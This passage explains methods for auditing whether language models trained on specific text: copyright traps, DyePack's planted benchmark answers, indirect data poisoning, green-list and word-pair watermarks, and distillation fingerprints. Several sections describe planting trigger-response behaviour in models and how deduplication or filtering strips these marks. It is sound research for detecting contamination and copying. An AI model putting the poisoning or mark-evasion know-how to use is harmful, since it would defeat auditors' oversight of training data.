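The researchers worked with the team training CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that learned from 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code. They put traps into 7,500 public-domain books. Most were nonsense sequences from another language model, 25, 50 or 100 tokens long, and each book had its own trap, repeated between 1 and 1,000 times. Training went through the books twice. Afterwards, the researchers compared the traps with sequences that they had generated in the same way but never planted. Their best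 score was the model's loss divided by the loss of a second model, Llama 2 7B, which corrects for sequences that any model would find easy. It gave these AUCs:

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

A 50-token trap was practically undetectable even after 100 copies. To test whether the model was ignoring the traps as noise, Meeus and colleagues also repeated real 50-token excerpts from the books 100 times. The AUC for these excerpts was 0.492, where 0.5 is chance, which rules out that explanation. Books without traps were no easier to detect, and two existing methods for detecting whole documents had AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524 on them.

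The best result, 0.748, means that a planted trap beats about 75% of unplanted ones on average. If the auditor has only one book, this is weak evidence, because a rank test on a single trap would have an average p-value of about 0.25. Several traps together give much stronger evidence. In a model that never saw them, each trap would beat 50% of the alternatives on average, with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. Over 13 books, the standard deviation of the average falls to 29/√13, or about 8 points. An average of 75% is about three standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.001. With 100 copies per book instead of 1,000, the auditor would need about 40 books to reach a similar p-value.

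The main drawback is the amount of trap text. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap would add 100,000 tokens to a book, and the books averaged only 98,000. No novelist would accept that, but Meeus and colleagues think the method is feasible for online publishers, who could spread the copies over many articles and hide them from readers. They put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard crawler collected it. Repeating a trap so many times also makes it vulnerable to deduplication, the removal of repeated text from training data.

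Some of their other results are more encouraging for auditors. Giving the model the 100 tokens before the trap raised the AUC from 0.627 to 0.685 for 50-token traps with 1,000 copies, although it didn't help with 100-token traps. Detection kept improving until the end of training without levelling off. Storing the model's weights at 4 bits of precision, which makes a model smaller and slightly worse, lowered the best AUC only to 0.697.

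It's hard to say how this applies to today's largest models. They have far more parameters and so more capacity to memorise, but they may also train on much more text, which makes each trap a smaller share of the training data. Nobody outside the large developers can easily repeat the experiment at that scale.

### Memorable or inconspicuous

Training on unusual text is easier to detect. Meeus and colleagues sorted their traps by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model (here, Llama 2 7B). For 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least. But an unusual canary may also be harder for an auditor to hide from someone searching the data.

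Much of the research on canaries comes from privacy auditing, where this conflict hardly arises. A privacy auditor plants canaries to measure how much a training procedure reveals about individual records. The auditor normally controls the training data, and nobody is trying to remove the canaries, so they can be as strange as the auditor likes. An auditor who suspects a developer of cheating can't simply copy these designs.

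An auditor could use a random string of 12 letters and digits, which has about 3 × 10²¹ possible values, or 71 bits, but stands out in a paragraph of prose. Another option is four rare words drawn from a list of 1,000, such as "gneiss obelisk quince tarpaulin", which have a trillion combinations, or 40 bits. The words would pass a spelling check, but a reader would notice that they don't form a sentence.

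The least conspicuous option is an ordinary paragraph with ten places where either of two synonyms fits. The auditor picks between them at random, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions and at most 10 bits. But a model assigns a higher probability to "begin" than to "commence" whether or not it trained on the paragraph, and ten such differences can easily outweigh the small effect of that training. Dividing the model's loss by another model's loss removes some of this noise. The perplexity result suggests that the random string would be the easiest to detect and the synonyms the hardest, though Meeus and colleagues didn't compare these designs.

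Some text may be both random and ordinary. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) use random strings that are already common in training data, such as cryptographic hashes (fixed-length fingerprints of files) and shortened web addresses. An auditor can generate many alternatives in the same format to use as the comparison set. This allows something close to a rank test on documents that people published years ago without planting a canary. Rossi and colleagues report that the method works for privacy audits without retraining the model, and for testing whole datasets without a private set of unseen texts.

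However, the identifiers they use aren't secret, so anyone with the document, including the developer, can see the hash and run the same test. A hash that identifies a change to a program may also be copied into bug reports and forum posts, in which case a low loss on it doesn't show that the model trained on the original page. An auditor could avoid both problems by planting a freshly generated hash where readers expect to see one, such as in a software benchmark, but in a collection of poems it would be as conspicuous as any other random string.

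### Canaries that need only text

An auditor needs token probabilities to measure the loss, but many commercial models no longer provide them. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2026) describes a test for ordinary, unmarked data that doesn't require them. The auditor fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the data and measures how much its outputs change, because they change more when the model was already trained on that text. But the method still needs comparison texts that are known not to have been in the training data, which is the main weakness of after-the-fact tests.

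In *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark's author plants questions with randomly chosen answers, then checks whether a model returns those answers. The test needs only the model's text output, and the author can calculate its false-positive rate.

The researchers first tried a simple version on part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten answer options per question. They added the sentence "Trust your intuition—select one!" to a tenth of the questions and marked A as the answer to all of them, whether or not it was correct. After one pass of fine-tuning on the altered benchmark, Llama 2 7B chose A on 97.5% of these questions, up from 9.2%. (Training on the unaltered test questions had raised its score from 16.1% to 47.5%, which shows how much a model can gain by cheating.)

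A single phrase isn't enough to show that a model was trained on the document, though. Some models default to one option on questions they can't answer. If that happens to be the option the author planted, a model that wasn't trained on the document will appear to have been. With ten options, this happens up to 10% of the time. DyePack therefore uses several phrases and randomly picks an answer for each one separately.

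#### The false-positive rate

Let *B* be the number of phrases and *K* the number of answer options. For each phrase, the author picks one of the *K* options at random and marks it as the answer to every question containing that phrase. To test a model, the author finds, for each phrase, the model's most common answer to the questions containing it, and counts a match if that answer is the marked option.

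A model that never trained on the benchmark has some most common answer for each phrase, but that answer doesn't depend on the author's draw. The probability of a match is therefore exactly 1/*K* for each phrase. Because the draws are independent, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *B* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/*K*. The probability of at least *t* matches is

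P = Σ C(*B*, *i*) × (1/*K*)^*i* × (1 − 1/*K*)^(*B* − *i*), summed from *i* = *t* to *B*

where C(*B*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* phrases out of *B*.

With eight phrases and ten options for each, a model that was not trained on the document has a 1 in 100 million chance of matching all eight. Its chance of matching at least seven is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or about 7.3 in 10 million. One match is no evidence of training, because a model that was not trained on the document has a 57% chance of at least one.

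#### What DyePack caught

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on altered benchmarks and compared them with the originals. On MMLU-Pro with eight phrases, four of the fine-tuned models matched all eight and the fifth matched seven. None of the originals matched more than one. When the test used only one phrase, two of the five originals matched it by chance. On Big-Bench Hard, which has seven options in their setup, all five fine-tuned models matched all eight phrases, for a false-positive rate of about 1.7 in 10 million.

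The method also works for questions without answer options, if the author can sort the answers into groups. For Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, the groups were opening sentences such as "Ah, an interesting one!". Four of the models learned every planted opening. Llama 2 matched only four of six, which still gives a false-positive rate of 0.127%.

In a harder experiment, the researchers mixed 1,500 altered MMLU-Pro questions with 5,200 questions from Big-Bench Hard. The five models matched between five and eight of the eight phrases. Five matches have a false-positive rate of about 0.04%, so even the weakest result was good evidence.

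This still differs greatly from how contamination usually happens. All of these models were fine-tuned on the benchmark, and even the mixed dataset had only 1.6 million tokens. A benchmark that a crawler picks up is a tiny part of a training corpus with trillions of tokens. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* found stronger traces of individual documents from post-training than from pretraining in the cases it examined, so DyePack would probably miss more models if the benchmark had reached them only through a web crawl. Cheng and colleagues didn't have the computing power to test this. Their guarantee covers only false accusations, so they don't promise to catch every contaminated model.

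The marked answers to the planted questions are mostly wrong, so even honest users who score a model with the published answers get a distorted result. The benchmark's author can exclude those questions, but publishing the list would reveal the secret, so in practice the author might have to calculate the official scores.

### A secret response that isn't in the data

DyePack's planted answers are in the benchmark's files, where the developer can read them. Indirect data poisoning is meant to avoid this. The auditor draws a secret prompt and a secret response and publishes neither. The auditor then uses an optimisation program to write other text that, when a model is trained on it, makes the model more likely to give the secret response to the secret prompt. If this works, the developer could search its whole corpus for the response and not find it.

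The false-positive rate again comes from a binomial distribution. Suppose the auditor draws a response of five tokens, each at random from a vocabulary of 32,000. For each token, the auditor gives the model the prompt and the preceding response tokens, and counts a hit if that token is among the 20 to which the model gives the highest probability. For a model that never trained on the text, the probability of a hit is 20/32,000, or about 0.06%. Three hits out of five would happen by chance about twice in a billion tests.

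It is much less certain that the model will learn the response at all. The auditor doesn't have the developer's model while writing the text, so has to optimise the text on a stand-in model. The effect is less likely to carry over the more the two models differ, for example in how they split text into tokens. The optimised text may also look odd enough to attract attention in the corpus, even though the secret response isn't there.

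## How is a keyed watermark put into a benchmark and read back from a model?

A canary puts all of the auditor's evidence in one string or a few planted answers, so a developer who finds those has found all of it. A watermark spreads the evidence over thousands of ordinary word choices. Each choice provides very little evidence, so the auditor needs a lot of text.

Most of the experiments use the green-list watermark, which *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed as a way to recognise machine-written text. Anyone with the key can detect the watermark without access to the model that wrote the text. An auditor marks a benchmark by having a language model rewrite the questions with this watermark.

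### How the rewriting model marks a question

The model writes the new version one token at a time, and a program steps in before each token:

1. The program combines the key with the last few tokens, usually two, in a cryptographic hash function. Those tokens are the window.
2. The hash seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, usually of equal size.
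3. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and the program adds a constant, δ, to the scores of the green ones.
4. The model turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

The same key and window always give the same green list, so the auditor can reconstruct it later. A different window gives an unrelated list, so a word that is green after "mass of" may be red after "that the". The watermark therefore doesn't favour a fixed set of words that a reader could notice.

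Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against the red ones by e^δ. Suppose the model is choosing between "affects" (green, 20%) and "determines" (red, 80%). With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4 and the probability of "affects" rises to 65%. With δ = 4, the factor is about 55 and the probability rises to 93%. But if the model gives a red token a probability of 99.9%, even δ = 4 raises the green alternative to only about 5%. The watermark therefore mainly affects word choices where several words would fit, and mostly leaves names, formulas and fixed phrases unchanged. This helps to preserve the meaning, but it also means that mathematics and code can carry little of the watermark.

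### Counting green tokens

To find the mark in a text, the auditor recomputes the green list at each position and counts the tokens that fall on it. If the key played no part in the writing, the count behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For *G* green tokens in *N* positions,

z = (*G* − *N*/2) / (√*N*/2)

Suppose 550 of 1,000 tokens are green. Chance would give about 500, with a standard deviation of √1,000/2, or 15.8, so z is 50/15.8, or about 3.2, and the p-value is about 0.0008. The same 55% share would be weak evidence in 100 tokens (z = 1) and very strong evidence in 10,000 (z = 10).

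The 1,000 positions must be distinct, so the auditor scores each combination of window and next token only once. Benchmarks repeat stock phrases such as "which of the following", and the key produces the same green list each time the same window appears. If a phrase occurs 100 times with the same next token, counting every occurrence would treat one random outcome as 100 independent ones.

### Why a trained model repeats the pattern

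Training on a text makes each of its tokens slightly more probable in the context where it appeared. Most tokens in a watermarked text are green, so the trained model slightly favors green tokens. Researchers call this trace radioactivity. The model learns thousands of separate token preferences, each tied to a particular window, rather than the key or any general rule.

The trace is faint when the model writes freely because the green lists of different windows are unrelated. As Sander and colleagues pointed out in their 2024 work on radioactivity, learning to favor certain tokens after one window therefore doesn't affect the green count after another. If the model picks a green token 55% of the time after windows from the marked text, but only one in 20 windows in its free writing comes from that text, the overall green share is 50.25%. The auditor then needs about 400,000 tokens to reach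 the z of 3.2 that 1,000 tokens gave before.

In reading mode, every window comes from the marked text. The auditor runs that text through the model, records the model's most likely next token at each position, and scores these predictions. The auditor ignores the text's own tokens because the auditor made most of them green when marking the text.

A clean model, meaning one that never trained on the marked text, should predict green tokens half the time. It makes each prediction before seeing the next token, and the green list for a new window is unrelated to the earlier ones. But if the same window appeared earlier in the passage, the model can copy the token that followed it, which could make a clean model look contaminated. Sander and colleagues therefore skip those positions.

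For auditors who can't use reading mode, they suggest scoring only the tokens in the model's free writing that follow windows also found in the marked text. Huang and colleagues scored 60,000 to 110,000 such tokens per test but detected training at the 5% level in only 10 of 60 runs.

### Watermarked benchmarks

Sander and colleagues tried the whole process in 2025 on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions, and on 5,000 questions from MMLU. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite the questions, with a separate key for each benchmark, and then trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text. During the middle half of training, they replaced 4, 8 or 16 ordinary batches with a batch containing all three benchmarks, including the answers.

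Each cell below gives the p-value from reading mode and the rise in the model's score, in percentage points, for questions marked with δ = 4.

| Passes over the benchmarks | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | MMLU subset (325,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001; +4.3 | 0.06; +3.1 | 0.000002; +5.1 |
| 8 | 0.000003; +9.5 | 0.00003; +9.9 | below 10⁻¹²; +10.2 |
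| 16 | below 10⁻¹²; +18.2 | below 10⁻¹²; +24.9 | below 10⁻¹²; +23.5 |

The test detected cheating most clearly when the cheating had raised the model's score the most. Whenever the score rose by about 10 points or more, the p-value was below 1 in 10,000. The weakest result was for ARC-Challenge after four passes, when the model had gained 3 points but the benchmark was too small for the test to be conclusive.

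Sander and colleagues also varied the window's length, and their results show how much the number of distinct cases matters. On ARC-Easy after 16 passes, about 53% of the predictions were green at every length. With no window, the same green list applies everywhere, which left only 5,000 distinct cases to score and gave a p-value of about one in a million. A two-token window gave 47,000 cases. With 53% of those green, the formula gives a z of about 13, and Sander and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹.

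Smaller models needed more passes over the benchmark to gain the same number of points. Models with 1 billion, 360 million and 135 million parameters gained about 6 points on the MMLU subset after 4, 8 and 16 passes respectively, and all three had p-values of around 1 in 100,000. In these runs, the p-value tracked the inflation of the score more closely than it tracked the number of passes, which makes it useful for judging whether to trust a leaderboard. It isn't known whether this holds for models that train on a thousand times as much text. Sander and colleagues designed the method mainly for accidental contamination and don't claim that it withstands a determined attempt to evade it.

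#### Did rewriting change the questions?

On ARC-Easy, Llama 3 models of three sizes scored about the same on the original and rewritten questions and kept the same ranking, even when 80% of the tokens were green. Scores on the MMLU subset were less stable, with the smallest model's rising from 38% to 42%. Its score rose by a similar amount when the questions were rewritten without a watermark, so the rewriting itself seems to be the cause. Four points is almost as much as the model in the training experiment gained from four passes over the answers. The change in scores needn't matter if everyone uses the rewritten version, but it makes comparisons with older scores unreliable.

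The average score can also stay stable when rewriting breaks some of the questions. Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to compare original questions with green-list rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B. By its assessment, the correct answer stayed correct in about 91% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 92% of the ARC-Easy questions, but only 82% of those from MMLU. These figures rest on a model's judgments and come from a comparison meant to show the advantages of a competing method. Still, even half the MMLU failure rate would be too high for a benchmark that experts had spent months writing.

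Sander and colleagues suggest that people review each question and choose between several marked versions. Rewriting with a 70-billion-parameter model also fixed some of the failures, especially in mathematics. But the larger model needed a watermark strength of δ = 8 to reach the same share of green tokens that the 8-billion-parameter model reached with δ = 2, possibly because it concentrated more probability on fewer tokens.

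### A test against a million keys

The formula for the p-values in the table treats distinct positions as independent coin tosses. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, tried to reproduce such results and came to doubt this assumption. Even after they removed repeats, a particular key, set of documents and pretrained model could interact in ways the formula doesn't allow for.

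Kirchenbauer and colleagues replaced the formula with a rank test like the one for canaries, but with keys in place of strings. The auditor scores the model's predictions with the real key and with other randomly drawn keys, a million in all. This adds little computation, because the model's predictions stay the same and only the green lists change. The test can't give a p-value below one in a million, so the smaller values they report are extrapolated from a bell curve fitted to the other keys' scores.

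The researchers started with 1,500 documents about invented people and events, so that no model could have learned about them elsewhere. They split the documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups and had a model rewrite them, using a different watermark key for each group. They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on some of these groups mixed with ordinary text, 131 million tokens in all. The marked groups appeared between 1 and 16 times in training. Including repeats, the text marked with a single key ranged from 71,000 tokens (0.05% of the run) to 8.3 million (6.3%). For each marked model, they trained another on the same documents without the watermark.

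The table gives the AUC, here the probability that a model trained with a key scores higher on it than a clean twin does.

| Number of keys | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The top row comes from only two marked and two clean models per cell, so its values are rough. The bottom row has 96 trials of each kind.

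Repetition mattered more than the amount of marked text. Four of the settings exposed the model to roughly 550,000 tokens under each key. With 2 keys and one pass over a large group, the reported p-value was 0.65. It fell to 0.18 with 4 keys and two passes, to 0.07 with 8 keys and four passes, and to about 2 in a million with 16 keys and eight passes over a small group. A publisher who marks a huge archive that a developer uses once may therefore have weaker evidence than the author of a short benchmark that has been copied across the web.

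Detection also works better when the text is scored in the same layout the model was trained on. Training programs usually pack several documents into one long chunk. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues scored the chunks exactly as they had packed them, instead of testing each document alone, the AUC for 16 keys and four passes rose from 0.84 to almost 1. On a real model, only the developer could run this version of the test, because an auditor doesn't know which documents were packed together.

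#### Why one pass isn't enough

In a second experiment, the researchers diluted the marked text in runs of about 10.5 billion tokens. They used two groups of documents and two starting points, the pretrained Qwen3 model and the same architecture with random weights. Four schedules included the marked text once, at different points in training. The other six included it 4, 8 or 16 times, either spread evenly or in bursts. These are the ranges of p-values when the researchers tested each document alone:

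| Passes | Starting from the pretrained model | Starting from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.0001 to 0.0005 |
| 16 | 0.0002 to 0.007 | below 0.000001 |

The researchers couldn't tell the marked models from matching unmarked ones after one pass, which amounted to 0.005% of the training data. The earlier benchmark experiment always used at least four passes, so this result doesn't contradict it. The two teams' results roughly agree for models trained from random weights.

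So if a crawler picks up a benchmark once and the developer trains on it once, this test would probably miss it. That may be tolerable for a benchmark's author, because four passes raised the 1-billion-parameter models' scores by 3 to 5 points and a single pass would probably raise them less, although neither team measured this. The gap is more serious for a newspaper, which objects to the developer using its articles at all.

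#### Keys that score high on clean models

After one pass, the p-values look better for the pretrained model than for the one trained from random weights, but this isn't evidence that detection worked. One of the two keys tended to score high on models that started from the pretrained Qwen3, including clean ones that had never trained on text watermarked with that key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call such keys "warm". They found little or no difference between the two keys in models trained from random weights, which suggests that the warm key happened to match patterns the pretrained model had already learned.

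Across many keys, the p-values of clean models were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the test is fair on average over possible keys. But an auditor uses only one key. If that key happens to match the tendencies of a popular base model, every model built on that base may look suspicious, and testing more of them won't reveal the mistake because they share those tendencies.

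Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest testing keys on clean models before release and keeping a "quiet" one, which gives little signal on those models. This seems sensible, but strictly speaking the comparison keys should then pass the same filter, because otherwise the real key is no longer a random draw from the same pool. The test also can't cover base models that don't exist yet.

#### Loss-based methods did better, with more access

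Comparing losses worked better than the watermark on the same models. In the fine-tuning grid, the ordinary loss separated trained from untrained models perfectly in 19 of the 20 settings, with an AUC of 0.98 in the other. In the diluted runs, it separated them perfectly in nine of the ten schedules for each starting point, including three of the four single-pass schedules, but each schedule had only two models of each kind.

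This is surprising because such tests do badly on real models. The main reason for the result is that each test pooled hundreds of documents and compared a trained model with an otherwise nearly identical untrained one. On individual documents after a single diluted pass, the AUC of the loss was only 0.50 to 0.60. An outside auditor has one suspect model and no untrained counterpart, and can't tell from an AUC which loss is low enough to justify an accusation.

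These methods need unseen documents to set that threshold. Most also need the model's loss or token probabilities, and the most elaborate need enough computing power to train reference models. The watermark requires none of this and provides a p-value, but the auditor has to mark the text before release and needs the model's next-token predictions. Of the two approaches, only the loss-based methods can work for an archive that is already online.

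The auditor needs next-token predictions, which are hard to get from an API that returns only text. The auditor would have to send the start of a question, read one token of the model's reply, add the question's next token and send it again. ARC-Easy alone would take tens of thousands of calls, and many chat interfaces don't continue a user's text in this way.

### A watermark for chat-only access

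The method that Huang and colleagues published in May 2026 needs only the text of a model's answers. Its key is a secret list of 250 word pairs, which the auditor draws at random from the benchmark's 50th to 500th most common words. GPT-5 then edits the questions so that the two words of a pair occur together more often. If a question contains only one word of a pair, GPT-5 adds the other where it fits, or sometimes removes the first.

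For example, "Which best describes what keeps the Moon orbiting around Earth?" became "Which is found by scientists to best describe what keeps the Moon circling Earth?" The edits added "found" and "scientists" and removed "orbit". The new question has the same answer but is clumsier.

To test a model, the auditor asks it 20,000 times to write a quiz question. A program measures how strongly each pair of words is correlated in the answers and subtracts the correlation in the original benchmark. It then checks whether the secret pairs exceed a fixed threshold more often than the other pairs the auditor could have drawn. If 2% of all candidate pairs exceed the threshold, chance would put about 5 of the 250 secret pairs above it. Finding 14 would give a p-value under one in a thousand.

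The guarantee against false alarms is stronger here than for the green-list formula. It relies only on the auditor's random draw of the pairs, so it holds even if the 20,000 answers aren't independent or some words naturally go together. The auditor must choose the threshold without looking at how the secret pairs score. When Huang and colleagues tried 1,000 random keys on each of two clean models, the share of false alarms generally stayed at or below the stated level. They found that STAMP, a rival method that compares a model's perplexity on the published text and on private rewrites of it, could raise false alarms in 15.8% of cases when its stated rate was 5%.

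The researchers fine-tuned four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. At the 5% significance level, the test detected training in 58 of 60 runs. TRACE, a competing method that also needs only text, detected it in 36. When they mixed the marked questions with paper abstracts, the test remained useful, at least for the larger models. With 3.3% of the fine-tuning tokens marked, the median p-value was below 0.05 for all four models. With 0.7% marked, it was 0.014 and 0.048 for the two larger models and nearly 0.2 for the smaller ones.

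Even 0.7% is about nine times the largest share of marked text in the 10-billion-token runs by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and the models here trained on the data three times. Huang and colleagues didn't test pretraining, so nobody knows whether word pairs would still be detectable if marked text made up as small a share of the data as it did in those runs.

Running the queries takes modest resources. Each asks the model for one short question, and in a follow-up with Llama 3 8B, 5,000 queries were enough for a p-value below 0.01 on all three benchmarks. The prompt contains no benchmark text, but thousands of identical requests would stand out in a developer's logs.

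The edits also did less damage than green-list rewriting. According to the judge model, they preserved the correct answer in 96% of MMLU questions, compared with 82% for the green list, but the edited questions were less fluent on the two ARC benchmarks. Part of the advantage may come from GPT-5 being a much better editor than Llama 3.1 8B. Green-list rewriting can't use GPT-5, because GPT-5's API doesn't let outsiders adjust token scores. But using GPT-5 has a drawback if the auditor later wants to test OpenAI's models, because the editing prompts send words from the secret pairs to OpenAI's servers.

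### When one developer tests another

Distillation is training a student model on the answers of a stronger teacher model. It costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch, and many developers forbid it in their terms of service. In January 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output. In a case like this, the teacher's developer is the auditor and can watermark the answers as its model generates them, so it doesn't need to rewrite anything.

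Unlike a benchmark's author, the teacher's developer doesn't know which texts the student trained on. The 2024 radioactivity experiments suggest that this is manageable if the student's weights are public. In one, Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student on data that was 5% watermarked, then ran various collections of the teacher's answers through it. The p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁶ when 0.1% of a collection had been in the student's training data, and around 10⁻¹⁶ when 5% had. The developer can therefore test with new answers on similar topics, but saved copies of the answers it sent to the suspect work much better.

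*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to strengthen the trace without degrading the teacher's answers. A plain green-list watermark raises every green token's score equally, including unlikely tokens that make the text worse and that a student would hardly learn to use. The new method concentrates on tokens that should have the largest effect on a student.

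The teacher's developer doesn't have the student, so it uses a small stand-in called a proxy model. Ideally, it would calculate for each possible next token how much training the proxy on that token would raise the proxy's preference for green tokens. Doing this for a whole vocabulary at every step would be far too slow. Xu and colleagues simplify the calculation by assuming that a change to any token's score is about equally easy for the model to learn. This is exactly true if training changes only the model's last layer, and an approximation otherwise. The adjustment to a token's score is then proportional to

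- *q* × (1 − *L*) if the token is green
- −*q* × *L* if the token is red

where *q* is the probability that the proxy gives to the token and *L* is the total probability that it gives to the green list.

Suppose *L* is 0.6. A green token with a probability of 0.5 gets an adjustment of 0.2, while a green token with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0004. A red token with a probability of 0.3 gets −0.18. The method therefore steers the teacher towards plausible green tokens and away from plausible red ones, and leaves improbable tokens almost unchanged.

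The test again measures the student's preference for green tokens, with a more cautious formula. For a green share *g* over *n* positions with distinct windows,

p = exp(−2*n*(*g* − ½)²)

For 550 green tokens out of 1,000, this gives 0.007, about eight times the p-value from the coin-toss calculation. With open weights, the auditor averages the probability the student assigns to green tokens. With a closed model, the auditor makes one query per context and samples one next token.

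In the main experiment, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter students on its solutions to 7,473 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They compared the two methods at settings where the teacher solved the same number of problems. The p-value was about 0.01 with antidistillation fingerprinting and 0.09 with the plain green list. Antidistillation fingerprinting also had the better trade-off for dialogue and programming, and when the student was a Llama model but the proxy was a Qwen model.

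A p-value of 0.01 would be weak evidence for a public accusation. A stronger fingerprint lowers the p-value but also makes the teacher less accurate. No company would accept a noticeable loss of accuracy for all its customers, so Xu and colleagues assume that a developer would switch the fingerprint on only for accounts it suspects of distillation. The student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers. They tested such mixtures at settings that gave the teacher similar accuracy, 52% with the new method and 47% with the plain green list. Both methods became weaker as the marked share fell. The new method gave stronger evidence at most shares, but neither had much effect at very low shares.

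Even a tiny p-value would show only that the student's training data contained text marked with the key, not that the student's developer meant to copy the teacher. Sander and colleagues give the example of crowd workers who are paid to write training examples but secretly have ChatGPT write them.

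## What can a developer learn from the marked text itself?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers planted a mark and then trained a model on the text exactly as they had marked it. A real developer cleans its data before training and can study the text for as long as it likes. It could learn three separate things:

- that some of its text is marked
- which text is marked
- what the key is or, for a canary, which string or answer the auditor will test for

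Auditors can usually safely reveal that they use marks. For example, according to *Watermark Basins*, Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026, so a rival that trains on those models' answers can know that they are marked. A benchmark's author could also announce that the benchmark is marked, which might deter some developers from training on it.

Letting the developer learn which documents are marked also does little harm, as long as it then discards them. The benchmark's author wanted the questions kept out of training, and a newspaper that objects to any use of its articles wants them kept out too. The harm comes when a developer can locate the mark precisely enough to remove it and train on the remaining text.

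| Mark | That text is marked | Which text is marked | The key or the auditor's draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published canary | Public | Public | Nothing to hide |
| Secret canary | Can be public | Secret | Secret, but anyone who finds the string has it |
| DyePack's planted answers | Can be public | Secret | Secret, but visible in the altered questions |
| Green-list or word-pair watermark | Can be public | The document can be public, but not which words carry the mark | Secret even from someone who has the text |
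| Indirect data poisoning | Can be public | Secret | Secret, and the response isn't in the text |

The last column shows the main reason to prefer a watermark to a canary. A canary is safe only while nobody notices it, but a developer can know exactly which benchmark is watermarked without knowing which of its words are green.

*Watermark Basins* goes further and assumes that nobody can tell marked answers from clean ones without the key, so a company that copies marked answers trains on them as they are. The assumption is reasonable for the watermarks it studies, which leave the overall probability of each next word unchanged. It's less safe for the green-list watermark, which makes some words more frequent.

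### What routine cleaning removes

A developer can also destroy a mark without learning anything about it, by removing repeated text from the training corpus. Such corpora contain a lot of repeated text, and developers remove much of it because models then train faster and often turn out better. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) describes the common methods. The creators of RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400, two large web datasets, removed duplicate passages of at least 50 tokens. Dolma's creators removed repeated paragraphs and documents. Other teams, including GPT-3's, compared short fingerprints of whole documents to find near-copies.

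Deduplication is bad for copyright traps, which need many repetitions. If it reduces 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap to one, the CroissantLLM results suggest that the AUC would fall from about 0.75 to 0.55, which is close to guessing.

Deduplication also affects watermarked benchmarks by removing extra copies, though it leaves their wording unchanged. Suppose eight websites have copied a benchmark. If the developer keeps one copy and trains on it once, the test will probably miss it, as it did in the single-pass runs by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. But if the developer makes several passes through the cleaned data, the model still trains on the benchmark repeatedly.

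Quality filters are a smaller threat. Some remove text in the wrong language or with too many special characters, and others remove text with high perplexity. A long hexadecimal string could trigger a special-character or perplexity filter, depending on how much ordinary text surrounds it.

Shilov and colleagues doubt that current filters would catch their traps, which imitate human writing, and argue that any filter strict enough to do so would also remove useful text. They didn't test this. The argument is also weaker for less predictable traps, which a perplexity filter would remove first. Those are the traps an auditor can detect most easily in a trained model.

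### Traps that aren't exact copies

An auditor can evade exact deduplication by making each copy of a trap slightly different. This works only if a model trained on ten versions of a passage learns something about all of them, an ability Shilov and colleagues call mosaic memory.

The 2024 experiment used 100 traps of 100 tokens each, with each trap assigned to a different public-domain book. Each book contained the original trap once and nine altered versions, in which a second language model had replaced some tokens with others that fitted the context. CroissantLLM was then fine-tuned on the books once, and the experiment measured how well the model's loss separated the original traps from 100 similar ones that hadn't been planted.

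Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. The table shows the results for ten versions and the average length of the longest passage that any two versions shared.

| Tokens replaced out of 100 | AUC, random positions | Longest shared passage | AUC, evenly spread positions | Longest shared passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 91 tokens | 0.90 | 91 tokens |
| 2 | 0.89 | 80 | 0.89 | 73 |
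| 4 | 0.87 | 61 | 0.86 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 42 | 0.83 | 22 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 26 | 0.75 | 11 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 14 | 0.65 | 6 |

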